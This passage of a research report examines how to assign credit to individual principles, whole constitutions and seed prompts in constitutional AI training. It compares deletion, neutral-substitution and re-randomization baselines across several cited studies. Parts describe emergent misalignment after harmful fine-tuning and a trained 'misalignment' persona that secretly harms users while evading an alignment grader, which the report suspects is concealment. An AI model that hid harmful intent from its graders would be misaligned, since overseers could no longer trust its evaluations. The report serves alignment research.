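The comparison with feature attribution holds for the arithmetic but is weaker for deletion. A model with a fixed-size input needs a number in every position, and that number can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, describe a linear model that uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction about a man. With a baseline of zeros, gender gets a credit of 0 if the data codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes them as 1, although the two versions make identical predictions.

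Because a constitution has no fixed length, the developer can delete a line and rerun the pipeline to see what happens, without choosing a number to stand in for the missing line.

Deleting a principle gives the other principles and the judge's default behavior more influence. The effect on the other principles is particularly strong if the pipeline draws one at random for each comparison, because they are then drawn more often. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of principles is not a complete decision rule, because the model that applies it must decide which principles matter and how to settle conflicts. They compared a judge that read the whole list with a simple majority vote of the same principles, and the two chose the same answer in only 73.4% of cases. Deleting A therefore changes how the judge weighs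 everything else on the list, and the measured credit includes that change.

When a developer deletes training data, other data may fill the gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to dangerous biology before training language models from scratch. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, and they repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training at 550 billion tokens (pieces of text). For a later stage, they used a weaker version of the filter and replaced the removed documents with other scientific text that had passed a second check. In this report's terms, the main stage used deletion and the later stage used neutral substitution.

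Removing something without replacing it causes a different problem, because the model also gets less training. Zhang and colleagues tested their estimates of credit for whole training stages by skipping a stage and starting the next one from the model saved just before it. Their comparison therefore combined the effect of the stage's content with the effect of less training. *Rescuing Your Pruning* (2026) separates these effects by comparing each model trained without one kind of data to a model trained with the same number of examples removed at random. In the invented pipeline, a developer who loses some prompts by deleting S could make the same comparison by removing the same number of prompts at random from the actual training set.

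Even specific examples can be removed in several ways. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) compared three ways to delete the same records from the training of a small language model. One left the records' places empty, another took them out before each step of the computation, and the third repacked the remaining records into full batches. The resulting models were not identical, but that is little evidence that they behaved differently. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compared a broader set of changes. It selected 1,600 of 64,000 training examples and retrained the model separately after deleting them, giving them more weight, and rewriting their answers. Because the examples stayed the same, the researchers could separate the effect of which examples they chose from the effect of how they changed them. A study that applied all three baselines to one principle would have the same advantage.

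### Inputs that act on each other

Principles and seed prompts also differ from separate collections of training data. Tamine and colleagues can combine two sources by pooling their data. Under idealized training, each source then shifts the model's preferences between answers by an amount that does not depend on the other sources. The researchers can therefore train n models, one per source, and calculate the results for every combination, instead of training 2ⁿ − 1 models.

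The shortcut would not work for A and S. The seeds determine which questions the judge receives, and the principle determines which answers it keeps, so the training set includes medical questions with harm-avoiding answers only when both inputs are present. Adding the set from A alone to the set from S alone would leave these out, so the developer has to run the combination to know what it does.

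For a long constitution, nobody could run every combination of principles. *C3AI* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 58 principles, and running every combination of those would require about 288 quadrillion pipelines.

Statistical models can estimate the results for some of the missing combinations. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) divided the training data for a small reasoning task into 24 groups, some of which could replace each other while others were useful only together. They trained a model on each of 1,024 of the almost 17 million possible combinations and used the results to predict those for the rest. The error was 89% lower than with a method that assumes each group always contributes the same amount. A thousand runs are practical for a small model on an artificial task, but much less so for a pipeline that generates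 and evaluates its own data.

### Noise between training runs

A training pipeline gives somewhat different results each time it runs, so *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the outcome of training on a dataset as an average over this randomness. In a constitutional pipeline, the average should also cover variation in the generated data, since the same seeds and principles produce different prompts and judgments on each run.

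Random variation between training runs can be larger than the credit being divided. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in training. In the most extreme case, one of the five models fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. That 9-point gap is larger than the 7 points of credit to be shared under re-randomization. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that differences between repeated runs of one training recipe were about twice as large as the error researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions.

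The number of runs a developer needs depends on the baseline. If repeated runs of any one pipeline are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 points, a leave-one-out difference between two results has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 points. A Shapley credit for two inputs combines four results with a weight of ½ each, so its standard deviation is √(4 × ¼ × 3²) = 3 points. One run of each pipeline is enough to show that the seeds have a large credit under deletion, since 37.5 is more than twelve times the standard deviation. A's credit of 2.5 under re-randomization is smaller than the standard deviation. Averaging six runs for each of the four results reduces the standard deviation to about 1.2 points, roughly half of A's credit. Drawing different seeds or principles adds further variation.

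Developers can reduce the noise by matching the runs. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 models to check the effects of removing each of 50 training examples individually. Within each matched group, the models started from the same initial settings and saw the remaining examples in the same order. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) also matched its runs to compare two constitutions, using the same random seeds, number of training steps and mix of prompts. Full matching is harder when the developer changes the seed prompts, because the new training set contains different questions and can't keep the original order.

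## Removing one principle from a sampled list

The original Constitutional AI method gives the judge only one randomly drawn principle for each comparison. If a principle is deleted from the list, the program draws one of the others instead, so deletion is implicitly a form of substitution.

### Where a deleted principle's share goes

Bai and colleagues wrote two separate lists of 16 principles, one for rewriting answers and one for comparing them. The comparison list is easier to analyze. The judge compared 182,831 pairs of answers for harmlessness, so it used each principle for about 11,400 pairs. If the team had deleted one principle, the judge would have used each of the other 15 for about 760 more pairs, and the number of labels would have stayed the same.

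Let K be the number of principles, all equally likely. Let tᵢ be the rate at which the judge picks the safer answer under principle i, and let m be its average rate under the other principles. With the full list, the judge picks the safer answer at a rate of [tᵢ + (K − 1)m]/K. Without principle i, the rate is m. The difference is

credit under deletion = (tᵢ − m)/K.

Suppose the developer instead puts a neutral instruction in the principle's place, and the judge picks the safer answer at a rate of t₀ when it sees that instruction. Only one comparison in K changes, so

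credit under neutral substitution = (tᵢ − t₀)/K.

The table applies both formulas to three invented principles in a list of 16.

| Principle | tᵢ | m | t₀ | Credit under deletion | Credit under neutral substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As effective as the others | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Useful, but weaker than the others | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| The only one that covers its subject | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.019 |

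The first principle gets no credit under deletion, although replacing it with the neutral instruction would reduce the number of safer choices by about 3,400 in a data set as large as Bai and colleagues'. The sign of the second principle's credit depends on the baseline. The two baselines give the third principle nearly the same credit, because the other principles work little better on its subject than the neutral instruction does.

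Bai and colleagues' comparison list contains principles of both the first and the third kind. Harmlessness is an explicit criterion in 11 of the 16, so deleting any one of those 11 should have little effect on how often the judge picks the less harmful answer. Only one principle is about choosing the answer that is more "age-appropriate" and "family-friendly", so it could get substantial credit under either baseline if v is the share of answers suitable for children.

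Under deletion, the leave-one-out credits of all the principles add up to zero. If T is the average rate for the full list, the deletion formula can be written as (tᵢ − T)/(K − 1), and differences from an average sum to zero. The total is therefore the same for an excellent list as for a useless one, and a principle gets positive credit only if it is better than the rest of the list. Under neutral substitution, the credits add up to T − t₀, the difference between the list's average rate and the neutral instruction's rate.

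The Shapley value avoids this problem with deletion because it also includes pipelines that lack most or all of the principles. Suppose every principle has a rate of 0.9 and the judge's rate without any principle is 0.6. The first principle added raises the rate by 0.3, and the others add nothing. Each principle comes first in one sixteenth of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.3/16, or about 0.019. This matches the result for neutral substitution because the judge's default rate and its rate under the neutral instruction are both 0.6.

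Re-randomization follows the same pattern. If the developer replaces the principle with others drawn at random from a pool whose average rate is r, the credit is (tᵢ − r)/K. If the pool's principles are much like those already on the list, the credit is almost the same as under deletion.

### From labels to the trained model

These formulas describe the labels. The trained model may respond much more or much less strongly than the labels change.

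Bai and colleagues used the judge's probabilities as labels, so an answer could be labeled 70% preferred. In one version of the method, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This made its probabilities extreme, so the team limited them to between 40% and 60%. If the judge gives the safer answer a probability of 95% under one principle and 70% under another, both labels become 60%, and the first principle gets no extra credit, whatever the baseline.

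The preference model can also respond nonlinearly. When a standard preference model fits its labels exactly, it scores the safer answer higher by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate at which the labels favor that answer. Replacing the first principle in the table with the neutral instruction lowers p from 0.90 to 0.88. The gap in scores falls from 2.2 to 2.0, so the safer answer still scores well above the other. For a pair on which the judge's labels are almost evenly split, a similar change could lower p from 0.51 to 0.49. The other answer would then score higher, and reinforcement learning would push the assistant toward it.

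The formulas also assume that deleting a principle leaves the judge's behavior under the others unchanged. This may not be quite true in Bai and colleagues' pipeline, because the judge's prompt included worked examples of earlier comparisons, each with its own randomly drawn principle. A deleted principle would disappear from these examples too, which could affect the judge's choices under every other principle.

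The formulas do not apply directly to the rewriting list, because the model rewrites each answer four times and a new principle is drawn each time. A given principle has about a 23% chance of being drawn at least once per request. Bai and colleagues observed that the first rewrite usually removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only small improvements. If almost any principle can prompt that first improvement, deleting one will rarely change the final answer.

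### Shorter lists and more general principles

Bai and colleagues tested lists of different lengths for the rewriting stage and scored the rewritten answers with a preference model trained on human judgments. The number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness. The deletion formula predicts this for a list of similar principles, since the average rate stays the same regardless of the list's length. But Bai and colleagues did not train a separate assistant for each list, so their result covers only the rewritten answers.

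The length of the list may still affect other behaviors. Bai and colleagues believed that more principles made the rewritten answers more varied, which would help the assistant explore different responses during reinforcement learning, but they did not measure this. They also reported that drawing from 16 principles in the comparison stage gave a noticeably more robust preference model than using one principle for every label. A study that deletes one principle at a time and measures average harmlessness would not detect the effect of variety, because variety depends on the whole list.

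After too much reinforcement learning, some assistants became harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers to harmful requests. The team rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, and behavior seemed to improve. A developer who measured only harmlessness could miss the purpose of these rewritten principles and give them no credit.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether one general principle could replace a list of specific ones. The general principle was roughly "do what's best for humanity", but they wrote nine versions of it and drew one at random for each comparison. The specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. In their most controlled experiment, the judge labeled the same questions and pairs of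 answers under each constitution, and the team trained a preference model on each set of labels.

At 175 billion parameters, both preference models learned to give most of the unwanted traits lower scores, and the model based on the specific constitution did slightly better. The model based on the general constitution was weakest on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where it favored the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, but it did better on two tests of more conventional helpfulness and harmlessness. Which constitution deserves more credit therefore depends on v, even when the rest of the pipeline is the same.

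Kundu and colleagues also trained smaller preference models on the same labels. The general constitution appeared effective at 175 billion parameters but not at 52 billion or below, a difference the labels cannot explain. A principle can therefore change the labels a great deal and still get little credit if the model trained on them is too small.

Kundu and colleagues also changed the pairs of answers while keeping the questions, principles and judge the same. Preference models learned the specific traits better when a model with 6.4 billion parameters had written the answers than when one with 175 billion had. They suggested that this was because the smaller model's answers were more varied. If both answers in a pair are nearly identical, no principle can make much difference to what the preference model learns. The rate tᵢ therefore depends on the answers as well as the wording of the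 principle.

The study also tested three of the four combinations of constitution and questions needed to divide credit between principles and prompts. A third preference model used the general constitution with 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits, and it detected harmful answers better than the one trained on the narrower questions. The study did not test the specific constitution with the broader questions, so its results are not enough to calculate a Shapley value.

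Finally, Kundu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an assistant with the general principle and human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as an assistant that used Bai and colleagues' original principles. Both assistants trained on the same prompts, including many designed to provoke harmful answers. The finding suggests that a general principle can replace many specific ones for ordinary harmlessness, but it does not measure how much credit any single principle on the longer list deserves.

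### Fifteen principles instead of 58

*C3AI* tests deletion more directly, because its shorter list is a subset of the longer one. The researchers trained two versions of a small model based on Llama 3 on 11,230 conversations. One version used principles drawn at random from a list of 58, and the other used 15 of those 58.

The researchers chose the 15 principles by comparing their effects on a judge. They treated two principles as related if both led the judge to choose the same answers, then removed redundant principles and kept those that were well connected to a stable group. The method needs no human labels, and they applied it to 300 conversations they did not use for training.

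| Test | 58 principles | 15 principles | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

If the 43 dropped principles count as one input, their credit under deletion is −0.099 for resisting attempts to bypass safety training and 0.012 for resisting misuse. If the principles are drawn equally often, each of the 15 remaining ones would guide about 749 choices instead of 194, so the result compares the dropped principles with more frequent use of the others. The negative figure therefore doesn't mean that the dropped principles were harmful in themselves. The researchers trained only one model on each list, so some of the difference may be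 noise.

The last column shows the starting model, which had none of the additional training on the 11,230 conversations. Its lower safety scores therefore reflect the effect of the whole procedure, not the constitution alone. To isolate the effect of the principles, the researchers would have needed to train another version on the same conversations, with the judge choosing answers using its default judgment instead of the principles.

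*C3AI* also tested how well the two models followed each of the 58 principles. A separate judge compared their answers to 300 requests with those of the starting model. Under a principle about caution with medical advice, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained on all 58 principles 62.0% of the time. The shorter list of 15 left this principle out, but the judge preferred the answers of the model trained on that list 63.3% of the time, so removing the principle had no visible effect on whether the model followed it.

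Using a principle more often did not necessarily help either. A principle about ethical sensitivity was on both lists, and its expected share of the labels almost quadrupled on the shorter one. Under this principle, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 23.3% of the time with the long list and 21.0% with the short one. With 300 requests, each percentage has a standard error of two to three points, so the small difference between them is not meaningful. But the lack of a large gain suggests that a principle's share of the labels is a poor guide to how well the trained model will follow it.

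### What the judge does by default

The rate t₀ depends on the judge as well as the neutral instruction. *C3AI* compared a Llama 3 judge's choices between answers under each of 185 principles with people's choices. When people had chosen the more helpful answer, the judge's choices matched theirs 58.6% of the time on average. Under the instruction to choose "the better answer", which has almost no content, the match was 68.5%, higher than under most of the principles. If v is agreement with these human choices and this instruction is the neutral substitute, a typical principle gets negative credit.

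Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues measured how much a constitution adds to such a default in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). Their method infers a short list of principles that could explain a set of choices. They then tested whether a judge given this list could reproduce the choices. For comparison, another judge chose the better answer without a constitution.

| Choices to reproduce | Judge | Agreement by default (%) | With a constitution (%) | Difference (points) |
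|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed to match the default | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100.0 | 92.2 | −7.8 |
| Constructed to be unrelated to it | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37.8 | 86.7 | +48.9 |
| Constructed to oppose it | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0 | 84.4 | +84.4 |
| Real human choices | GPT-4o | 72.6 | 68.5 | −4.1 |
| The same human choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9 | 66.4 | +39.5 |

In the constructed data, the matching choices favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the unrelated ones favored things like cats over dogs. A constitution that agreed with the default got negative credit, even though the judge reproduced most of the choices when using it. One that opposed the default got a lot of credit. The two judges' prompts also differed in their general instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the constitution.

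A judge that reads a whole list needs a way to decide when no principle applies. Findeis and colleagues wrote two prompts for this. Both tell the judge to choose at random when no rule applies, but only the second, which they used to study differences between individuals, also tells it not to follow its own opinion. They intended the first to let the judge fill gaps in the constitution with its own knowledge of human preferences. A developer therefore cannot assume that an instruction to choose at random stops the judge from relying on its own judgment.

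The difference can have a large effect on credit. Suppose a principle is the only one that applies to a share q of the comparisons, and the judge picks the safer answer in 90% of them. If the developer deletes the principle and the judge still picks the safer answer 85% of the time by default, the credit is 0.05q. If the judge instead chooses at random, the rate falls to 50% and the credit is 0.40q, eight times as much.

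When the program draws one principle at a time, the judge often has to apply a principle that has little to do with the answers. For example, Bai and colleagues' rewriting list includes a principle about misogyny, which is irrelevant to most requests for help with hacking. When Clifford and colleagues used the inverse method on several data sets, the selected principles applied on average to between 7% and 26% of the training comparisons, depending on the data set and model.

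Suppose a principle applies to 15% of comparisons and raises the rate of safer choices in those comparisons from 0.6 to 0.9. If the judge keeps its default rate of 0.6 in all other comparisons, and the neutral instruction also gives 0.6, the principle's credit in a list of 16 is 0.15 × 0.3/16, or about 0.003. That is less than a sixth of the credit of a principle that has the same effect but always applies.

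The effect of a deletion also depends on how the pipeline combines the principles. In a majority vote, deleting a principle changes a label only if the vote was close. If a judge model is given the whole list, the deleted principle may have had no effect on its labels, or more effect than all the others. If the pipeline draws principles at random, each one has the same weight by design.

Clifford and colleagues found that vague principles caused some of the disagreement between a judge and a majority vote. Removing weak principles and rewriting others more clearly raised agreement from 73.4% to 78.4%. With the original principles, the judge reproduced 64.5% of human choices and the vote 60.7%. With the improved ones, the scores were almost equal, at 65.5% and 64.6%. They concluded that some of the judge's original advantage came from its own preferences rather than the constitution. Clearer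 principles leave less room for those preferences, which makes it easier to tell what the written text contributes.

Changing the judge can change the rates under the principles as well as the default rate. When two models considered the same original principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favored about 72% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time, so random variation accounts for only part of the disagreement.

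A constitution can improve a score only slightly if the default is already close to the maximum. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, tested ten open models on 400 medical dilemmas, with each of three constitutions and with a plain helpful-assistant setting. The constitutions were given as instructions to the finished models and were not used in training. Other models scored each response from 0 to 2 on four ethical principles.

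Beneficence (actively promoting the welfare of the people involved) averaged 1.89 out of a possible 2 without a constitution, so no constitution could have raised it by more than 0.11. Justice (fair treatment and attention to vulnerable groups) started at 1.36 and rose to 1.53 with a constitution based on World Health Organization guidance. A low credit for beneficence shows only that the models already scored well on it, not that the constitutions neglected it.

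A high default score limits positive credit but still leaves room for negative credit. With the World Health Organization constitution, Llama-3-8B's beneficence score fell from 1.78 to 1.37, and its average across all four principles fell from 1.57 to 1.25. The same constitution improved the overall scores of the other nine models.

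## Replacing one constitution with another

Deleting a whole constitution, unlike deleting one principle, often means skipping an entire stage of training, as in *C3AI*'s comparison with its starting model. If the developer replaces the constitution with another, that stage still takes place, so the difference in behavior depends more directly on what the two documents contain.

### Eleven personas from one procedure

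*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) presents a pipeline for giving an assistant a particular persona. Each of its 11 personas has a constitution of about ten principles written in the first person. The humor constitution, for example, includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Other personas include goodness, sycophancy and misalignment, in which the assistant secretly harms its users.

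The researchers also wrote several seed prompts for each principle, and a language model generated more from them. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered these prompts and a standard set of general ones while playing the persona. The smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, to make the smaller model answer more like the larger one. Finally, they trained the smaller model on 10,000 reflections it wrote about its own character and 2,000 conversations it held with itself.

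Switching to another persona changes both the principles and the seed prompts written for them. The larger model, the general prompts and the training steps stay the same.

### Resistance to harmful training

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the first demonstration, according to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), models trained to write insecure code gave misaligned answers to many questions unrelated to code.

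*Context Awareness* (2026), an online post about research from the ARENA fellowship, tested whether character training protects against this effect. The researchers used 12 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and all but one had character training. They fine-tuned three copies of each version, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on encouragement of dangerous sports. They asked every copy eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times each, which gave 1,200 answers per version. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted answers that scored 30 or less as severely misaligned.

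In the table, the credit of goodness is how many percentage points lower the rate of severely misaligned answers is with the goodness constitution than with the alternative in that row. The intervals treat the 1,200 answers as independent.

| Character training | Severely misaligned (%) | 95% interval (%) | Credit of goodness against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 5.7 to 8.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
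| Misalignment | 6.0 | 4.8 to 7.5 | 0 to 1.2 |
| Sarcasm | 5.3 | 4.2 to 6.8 | −0.7 to 0.5 |
| Mathematical | 5.0 | 3.9 to 6.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 |
| Sycophancy | 4.8 | 3.8 to 6.2 | −1.2 to 0 |
| Humor | 4.4 | 3.4 to 5.7 | −1.6 to −0.4 |

The credits are ranges because the post's text gives no exact rate for goodness. According to the post, humor and sycophancy have the two lowest rates and all 11 personas fall between 4.4% and 6.0%, so goodness must be between 4.8% and 6.0%. The same range applies to the five personas missing from the table (impulsiveness, loving, nonchalance, poeticism and remorse), so the credit of goodness against any of them is at most 1.2 points in either direction.

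### Values or procedure

The constitution about secretly harming users also did better than no character training, and the humor constitution did better than the goodness constitution, so the first row alone is not enough to conclude that good values protected the model.

The credit given to the goodness persona, measured against no character training, is the sum of two differences. The first is between goodness and the average of the other ten personas, and it ranges from −1.0 to 0.8 points in the reported figures. The second is between that average and no character training, and it ranges from 1.4 to 2.0 points. This second difference is the benefit of training on a typical persona from this set, so it reflects what the personas have in common more than the values of any one of them.

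Averaging over the other personas is a form of re-randomization, with the ten constitutions as the distribution D. Maiya and colleagues chose these personas by hand, and a different set could give a different average.

Sampling error is large compared with these credits. The difference between two versions has a standard error of about one point, so goodness's credit, measured against no training, is between 1 and 2.3 standard errors. Humor's 2.6-point advantage over no training is clearer, but its 1.6-point advantage over misalignment could be due to chance.

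The true uncertainty is probably larger, since many of the answers respond to the same question and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of persona and harmful dataset. All 11 comparisons against no training also use the same baseline results. If those results were unusually bad by chance, every persona would look protective.

The version without character training had an average alignment score of 80.0, and all 11 personas averaged between 84.6 and 85.8. Goodness therefore gets credit for 4.6 to 5.8 points when compared with no character training, but at most 1.2 points in either direction when compared with any other persona.

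The researchers also found that, during harmful fine-tuning, the goodness model's internal activity moved less in the direction associated with misalignment than that of the model without character training. The baseline is again a model without this training, so the comparison can't show whether the protection came from the values or the training procedure.

The misalignment persona may look safer than it is. Its constitution includes the line "I rarely express open hostility", and the grading model scored each answer separately. Before any harmful fine-tuning, this persona averaged 98.1 for alignment on a small test of 80 answers, even though its training had lowered its accuracy on a truthfulness test from 54.7% to 35.6%. The alignment score evidently misses much of what this constitution teaches, so some of the apparent protection may be concealment.

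### When the choice of constitution matters

The choice of constitution mattered much more on Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. After the same harmful fine-tuning, 17.2% of the sarcastic persona's answers were severely misaligned, while the goodness and loving personas gave none in 1,200 attempts each. Measured against the sarcastic constitution, the goodness constitution therefore gets 17.2 percentage points of credit on Llama, compared with −0.7 to 0.5 on Qwen.

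Sarcasm training also did worse than no character training on Llama, with an average alignment score of 65.9 against 85.0, so character training does not always protect a model. The researchers suggested that sarcasm training teaches a model to say the opposite of what it means, and that this interacts differently with what each model learned in pretraining. One of them later noted that Llama's worst answers repeatedly used the same contemptuous style, often beginning with "Oh yes", while Qwen's worst answers often weren't sarcastic.

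*Side Effects of Character Training* found that sarcasm and misalignment are connected on Qwen too. It used the versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had trained on the 11 constitutions, and had the models judge each other's responses to moral dilemmas under each constitution. Under the misalignment constitution, the sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original Qwen and the model trained on misalignment scored 115 points above it, on a scale where 400 points means a tenfold difference in the underlying score. Sarcasm can therefore change Qwen's behavior in a harmful direction without making it less resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

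The same study shows a different pattern when v is how well a model follows the goodness constitution. Training on that constitution raised the score by only 15 points over the original Qwen, compared with an average gain of 156 when each persona was judged under its own constitution, probably because Qwen's developers had already trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. All ten other personas scored below the original on goodness, so the goodness constitution gets more than 15 points of credit when any of them is the baseline.

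The goodness constitution gets most of its credit for resistance to harmful fine-tuning when the baseline is a model without character training. It gets more credit for making the model good when the baseline is a model trained on another persona, because the other personas made the model worse.

### A constitution without values

A constitution about humor or mathematics still gives the model a distinct character. Birardi, a researcher on *Context Awareness*, proposed a control with as little content as possible, a "neutral constitution" with principles such as "I respond to questions when asked" and "I read what the user writes before responding". The team would pair these principles with varied everyday prompts and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

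The proposal was a response to readers who doubted the researchers' preferred explanation, that character training teaches a model to recognize what kind of message it has received and respond accordingly. A model with this skill might treat harmful examples as a narrow task instead of a guide to how it should behave everywhere. One reader proposed a simpler explanation, that any additional fine-tuning makes a model harder to change later, and suggested training on random or neutral data for the same number of steps. Birardi also included this kind of control in the plan.

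The explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | With a neutral constitution | With ordinary fine-tuning of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Any extra training makes later change harder | Protection | Protection |
| The constitutional procedure makes behavior more stable | Protection | Little or no protection |
| Certain principles and situations teach sensitivity to context | Less protection than with the best personas | Little or no protection |

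Birardi described this work as still early in March 2026, and the team does not appear to have published results by early December.

The reader's suggestion is plausible because OpenAI found that a small amount of further fine-tuning could reverse emergent misalignment, even with data unrelated to the harmful examples. But that fine-tuning came after the training on harmful data, so the result does not show that ordinary fine-tuning beforehand would protect a model.

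A neutral constitution would leave some questions open. The principle about reading what the user writes may encourage attention to context, which the researchers think protects the model. The larger model would also still supply the preferred answers, so the smaller one could learn good behavior from it regardless of the constitution. To measure that influence, the team could have the larger model answer the same prompts with no constitution and train the smaller model on the results.

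The protection might also come from the seed prompts. Each principle in the existing constitutions comes with questions about many different situations, and Birardi suspected that this variety might contribute more to the protection than the principle itself. Birardi suggested testing this by keeping the principle fixed and varying the diversity of its questions. If protection fell as the questions became more alike, much of the credit now given to constitutions would belong to the seed prompts.

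The team had already written four constitutions of its own, and their results do not settle the matter. One, called Metacommunication, has principles about keeping different kinds of messages apart but none about being good. A model trained on it through the same pipeline gave severely misaligned answers 7.9% of the time, more often than with no character training. Another constitution combines similar principles with the goodness constitution, and training on it produced the lowest rate of all, 3.8%.

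The researchers collected only about 240 answers for each of these constitutions. The 95% intervals are roughly 5% to 12% for Metacommunication and 2% to 7% for the combined version, so either could be about as protective as an ordinary persona.

### Four moral outlooks and the same prompts

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, kept the prompts the same when they changed the constitution. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that they had trained only to be helpful, and wrote four constitutions of ten articles each:

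- the consequentialist constitution judges actions by their results;
- the deontological constitution sets duties that hold whatever the results;
- the virtue constitution asks for good judgment and character;
- the subordinate constitution, based on Aristotle's account of natural slavery, tells the assistant to serve goals that humans set.

For each constitution, Hermes 3 405B, a large model with little safety training, criticized and revised answers to the same 500 harmful requests. The researchers then trained the helpful-only model on the revised answers, along with 500 ordinary helpful ones. They tested the trained models on 240 other harmful requests, collecting five answers to each request. The helpful-only model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time.

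The credits in the table are reductions in harmful answers, in percentage points.

| Constitution | Harmful answers (%) | Credit against the helpful-only model | Credit against the average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4 | 87.7 | 5.6 |
| Deontological | 6.3 | 85.8 | 3.0 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 76.3 | −9.6 |

Every constitution, including the one that emphasizes obedience, gets a great deal of credit when the baseline is the helpful-only model. Most of this credit may belong to something the four pipelines share, such as training on 500 revised answers to harmful requests. Testing this would require Hermes to revise the same answers without a constitution.

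One example suggests that Hermes's interpretation matters. When a user asked how to ruin a coworker's reputation, the helpful-only model listed more than 35 ways. Under the subordinate constitution, Hermes criticized this response partly because the assistant had supposedly chosen the goal itself instead of deferring to the user, although the user had asked for the list. The constitution had other grounds for a refusal, since it also calls for social harmony and limits obedience to "lawful and reasoned commands". All four constitutions led to a refusal, but for different reasons.

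To see whether the trained models had learned these different reasons, Del Pinal and colleagues questioned them on 360 statements about ethics and authority. The next table shows how often each model agreed with the outlook of its own constitution. Here credit is the increase in that agreement, in percentage points.

| Constitution | Outlook tested | Helpful-only model (%) | Trained model (%) | Credit against the helpful-only model | Credit against the average of the other three |
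|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontology | 63 | 63 | 0 | 26 |
| Consequentialist | Utilitarianism | 61 | 82 | 21 | 49 |
| Virtue | Virtue ethics | 93 | 90 | −3 | 25 |
| Subordinate | Deference to authority | 57 | 33 | −23 | −14 |

The deontological constitution gets no credit for deontological views when the helpful-only model is the baseline. It gets 50 points when the consequentialist constitution is the baseline, because the consequentialist model agreed with deontology only 13% of the time. The deontological constitution also lowered agreement with utilitarianism from 61% to 16%. The virtue constitution had little room to raise agreement with virtue ethics, which was already 93%.

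The subordinate model's low agreement with deference is partly due to vague answers. It explicitly disagreed with only 5% of the deference statements, compared with 40% for the helpful-only model. This doesn't show that it learned deference in particular, because it almost never disagreed with statements about the other three outlooks either.

Del Pinal and colleagues tried to separate a constitution's specific effect from such general changes. They took the change in agreement with the constitution's own outlook and subtracted the average change for the other three. The result was 49.1 points for the consequentialist constitution, 20.4 for the deontological, 16.7 for the subordinate and −0.4 for the virtue constitution. The subordinate constitution's figure is misleading. Agreement with deference fell by 23 points, and the figure is positive only because agreement with the other outlooks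 fell further on average.

The researchers also repeated the training with two narrower sets of harmful requests, one about harassment and one about illegal acts. Averaged over the four constitutions, the rate of harmful answers was 8.6% with the original broad set, 13.1% with the illegal acts set and 24.8% with the harassment set. Within each set, the three constitutions based on ethical theories differed by at most 4.3 percentage points. The choice of prompts therefore affected safety more than the choice among these three theories. The consequentialist constitution was the least safe of the three with the broad set but the safest with the harassment set.

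The prompts also changed how much of a constitution's outlook the model adopted. With the helpful-only model as the baseline, the deontological constitution's credit for deontological views was 0 points with the broad set, 33 with the harassment requests and 31 with the requests about illegal acts.

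## Replacing the constitution with ordinary, neutral or opposite text

Every alternative in the persona experiments was also a constitution, so even the sarcastic model learned from a list of principles. Researchers can also replace constitutional documents with text that either gives an AI no principles or depicts the opposite behavior. They often do this in midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The constitutional documents used in midtraining are usually thousands of generated stories, articles and conversations, which researchers can replace with the same number of tokens of other text.

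Ordinary text comes from the same kinds of sources as pretraining data. A matched control is made by the same procedure as the constitutional documents, in the same size and style, but from a different source document. Opposite text shows AIs doing what the constitution forbids or following a rival set of aims.

### A handbook on careful work

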